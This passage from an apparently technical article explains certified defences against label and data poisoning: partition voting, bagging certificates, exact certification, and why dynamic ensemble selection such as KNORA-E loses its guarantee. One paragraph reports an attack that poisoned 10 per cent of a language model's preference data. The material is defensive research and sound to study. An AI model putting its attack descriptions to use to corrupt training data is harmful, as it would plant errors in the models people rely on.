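| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 0.8% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 | 0.06% |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 0.45% |

The highest rate is about 1 per cent, far below the 5 to 20 per cent that a builder may face from ordinary errors. More data would not close the gap. Even a unanimous vote of k classifiers can withstand at most k/2 changes, so withstanding a corruption rate of ρ among n labels takes at least 2ρn classifiers. Each classifier can then train on no more than 1/(2ρ) labelled examples on average, which is 50 at a rate of 1 per cent, 10 at 5 per cent (one per class in a ten-class task) and 5 at 10 per cent.

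Easy two-class tasks can be an exception. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version of the method kept a certified accuracy of 95.5 per cent with 5,952 of 13,007 labels (46 per cent) changed. The images of the two digits probably form distinct groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which digit.

Partition voting with the most data-efficient learner may be within a constant factor of the best possible defence. This would follow if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true. It states, roughly, that if a learner needs m clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/m bad examples among N.

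A certificate covers the worst possible attack, and real attacks may do much less damage. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an existing attack that manipulated 10 per cent of the data used to teach a language model which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded between 9 and 47 per cent of the time against a single model, but at most 3 per cent of the time against a vote of 20 models trained on separate parts of the data. An attack designed to defeat the vote might succeed more often.

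### The price in ordinary accuracy

The accuracies in the table are high because every classifier used features learned without labels from all the training images. An attacker who changes only labels cannot affect those features.

Levine and Feizi's more general method also covers added and deleted examples, so its classifiers can't share such features, and each learns only from its own part of the training data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, each classifier had about 1,000 images. The classifiers averaged 56.4 per cent accuracy, and their vote reached 70.2 per cent. With 1,000 parts of about 50 images each, these figures fell to 23.2 and 44.5 per cent.

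*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar loss on data that form a network of linked items. Letting the classifiers label more training examples for themselves and one another generally restored accuracy when there was no attack to between 70 and 80 per cent.

This defence is harder to apply to small tabular datasets. Splitting 320 rows, about the median in Walmsley's study, into 50 parts would leave each classifier with about six rows.

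### Certificates for bagging

Ordinary bagging offers no guarantee of this kind, because one changed label can reach a majority of its full-size bootstrap samples.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoid this by drawing much smaller samples. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and each sample has m draws from n examples, the answer survives r changed examples as long as

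(1 − r/n)^m > 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2.

The left side is the share of samples that contain none of the changed examples. With 60,000 examples, samples of 100, and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the answer is certified against up to 305 changed examples, or 0.5 per cent of the total. With samples of 60,000, a single change lowers the left side to 0.37, which is too low to certify even a unanimous vote.

On MNIST, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1 per cent accuracy against 100 changed examples, or 0.17 per cent of the data, using 1,000 classifiers that were each trained on a sample of 100 examples. Because they estimated the vote shares from a finite number of classifiers, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that at least one certificate is wrong, a risk that Levine and Feizi's certificates do not have.

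*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10. Partition voting certified about 46 per cent of test images against 10 added examples and 34 per cent against 20, while bagging certified less than 40 per cent and less than 25 per cent, respectively. The partition figures come from two different ensembles, with 50 and 250 parts, so one ensemble would not give both.

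A compromise is to let samples overlap but limit how many voters each example can reach. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with a fixed formula that assigns examples to samples. If no label reaches more than g of the G voters, an attacker has to change more than G/(2g) labels to reach a majority.

Chen and colleagues also point out that most certificates are calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget separately against each test input. A real attacker has one budget for all of them, so accuracy under attack over a whole test set should be higher than the guaranteed accuracy. The difference can be small, though. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and an attacker who could add or remove one example, Wang and colleagues found that counting the budget once for the whole test set raised the guaranteed accuracy from 67.9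 to 68.8 per cent.

### Stronger certificates in 2025 and 2026

The assumption that one changed label is enough to change a classifier's vote is often too pessimistic. If each classifier in the 34–16 vote switches only after five labels are changed, an attacker who must switch ten of them needs 50 changes.

LabelCert, a 2025 method, can find the exact number of label changes that a very wide neural network withstands, but only for datasets with a few hundred labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation fast enough for standard image datasets and combines the results for the separate classifiers into a certificate for the vote.

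Their best ensembles had few parts. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 changed labels (0.44 per cent) with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 (0.6 per cent) with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The 219 is not directly comparable with Levine and Feizi's 392, because these medians cover only correctly classified images and come from a different kind of classifier.

A single model sometimes did better still. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 changed labels (2 per cent) without any partitioning, whereas Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500. The single model was a heavily regularised SVM. Its prediction is in effect a vote of all the training labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the input. Few labels carry much weight, so an attacker has to change many. The certificate is exact only for an infinitely wide network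 and holds approximately for real ones.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) extend the bagging certificate by adding random noise to the features and labels in each sample. Adding label noise helped only on two-class tasks. For the digits 1 and 7, they certified some predictions against an attacker who could corrupt up to 3.5 per cent of the training examples by changing labels and slightly altering images. Their MNIST ensembles had 10,000 classifiers.

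### Why dynamic selection loses the guarantee

Partition voting has a certificate because each training label affects only one voter. Dynamic selection uses each label in the selection set to score every classifier in the pool, so one changed label can alter all the scores.

Suppose KNORA-E selects among the 50 classifiers from the earlier example, where class A won the vote 34–16. The input's nearest neighbour belongs to A, and only five classifiers label it B. Those five also answer B for the input. If the attacker changes that neighbour's label to B, KNORA-E rejects the 45 classifiers that labelled it correctly and keeps one or more of the five. This single change makes the answer B, whereas the static vote withstands at least eight changes.

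KNORA-U still has a small guarantee because changing one selection label adds or removes at most one vote per classifier. Suppose the 34 classifiers that favour A each match six of the seven neighbours and the 16 that oppose it each match five. A then leads by 204 votes to 80, a margin of 124. Each changed label can reduce that margin by at most 50, so the answer survives at least two changes.

Combining several selection rules may not help. *A post-selection algorithm for improving dynamic ensemble selection methods* (2023) describes a system that runs several rules and picks the most promising result for each input. All of its rules use the same neighbours, so one changed label can cause errors in all of them.

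Choosing the single best classifier is safer, because the attacker has to overturn its lead on the whole validation set. Each changed label reduces that lead by at most two correct answers. If the best classifier gets 30 more of 1,000 validation labels right than any other, it stays ahead even after the attacker changes 14 of them, or 1.4 per cent. Wrong labels in the training data can still make the classifier itself less accurate.

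Attacks on feature selection, the related task of choosing which features a classifier should use, suggest that the danger is practical. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) reports that after an attacker added a few training examples, the chosen features matched the original choice no better than a random selection would.

### What would restore a bound

No one appears to have published a certificate for dynamic selection. The obvious first step is to select classifiers using a trusted set of examples, with hand-checked labels that the attacker cannot change. If the classifiers also train on separate parts of the training data, and the features used to find neighbours do not depend on the training labels, each changed label again affects only one classifier.

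That is still not enough to give a bound for OLA, which lets one classifier make the whole decision. The attacker can target that classifier and may need to change only one label. A bound also requires a limit on how much weight any one classifier can have.

KNORA-U has such a limit because no classifier gets more than seven votes. In the example with 204 votes to 80, one changed training label can at worst turn six votes for A into seven for B, which cuts A's lead by 13. The lead of 124 therefore survives nine changes, about as many as the static vote. This calculation covers only one rule and one input, and nobody seems to have tested how large such certificates would be on real data.

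*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) studies a similar problem, in which an attacker corrupts the training data and a trusted validation set guides the choice of a model's settings. In its experiments, a larger trusted set did not always reduce the damage, which is a reason for caution about trusted data.

A second approach is to run dynamic selection within each part. Levine and Feizi's theorem applies to any deterministic learning method, so each part can have its own small pool and selection set and cast one vote. A 34–16 result still holds after eight or nine changes, as before, even with no trusted labels.

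Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, did something similar with a small ensemble in each part, but without dynamic selection. They averaged the outputs of 32 networks per part, then held a second vote in which every part chose between the two leading classes. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, their method certified 47.6 per cent of test images against 20 added or removed examples, compared with 19.4 per cent for ordinary partition voting. Most of the gain came from averaging the networks, since the second vote added at most 3.7 points.

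Replacing that averaging with dynamic selection would require splitting each part again. With 50 parts, each part has about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and setting aside a fifth for selection would leave about 800 to train the pool.
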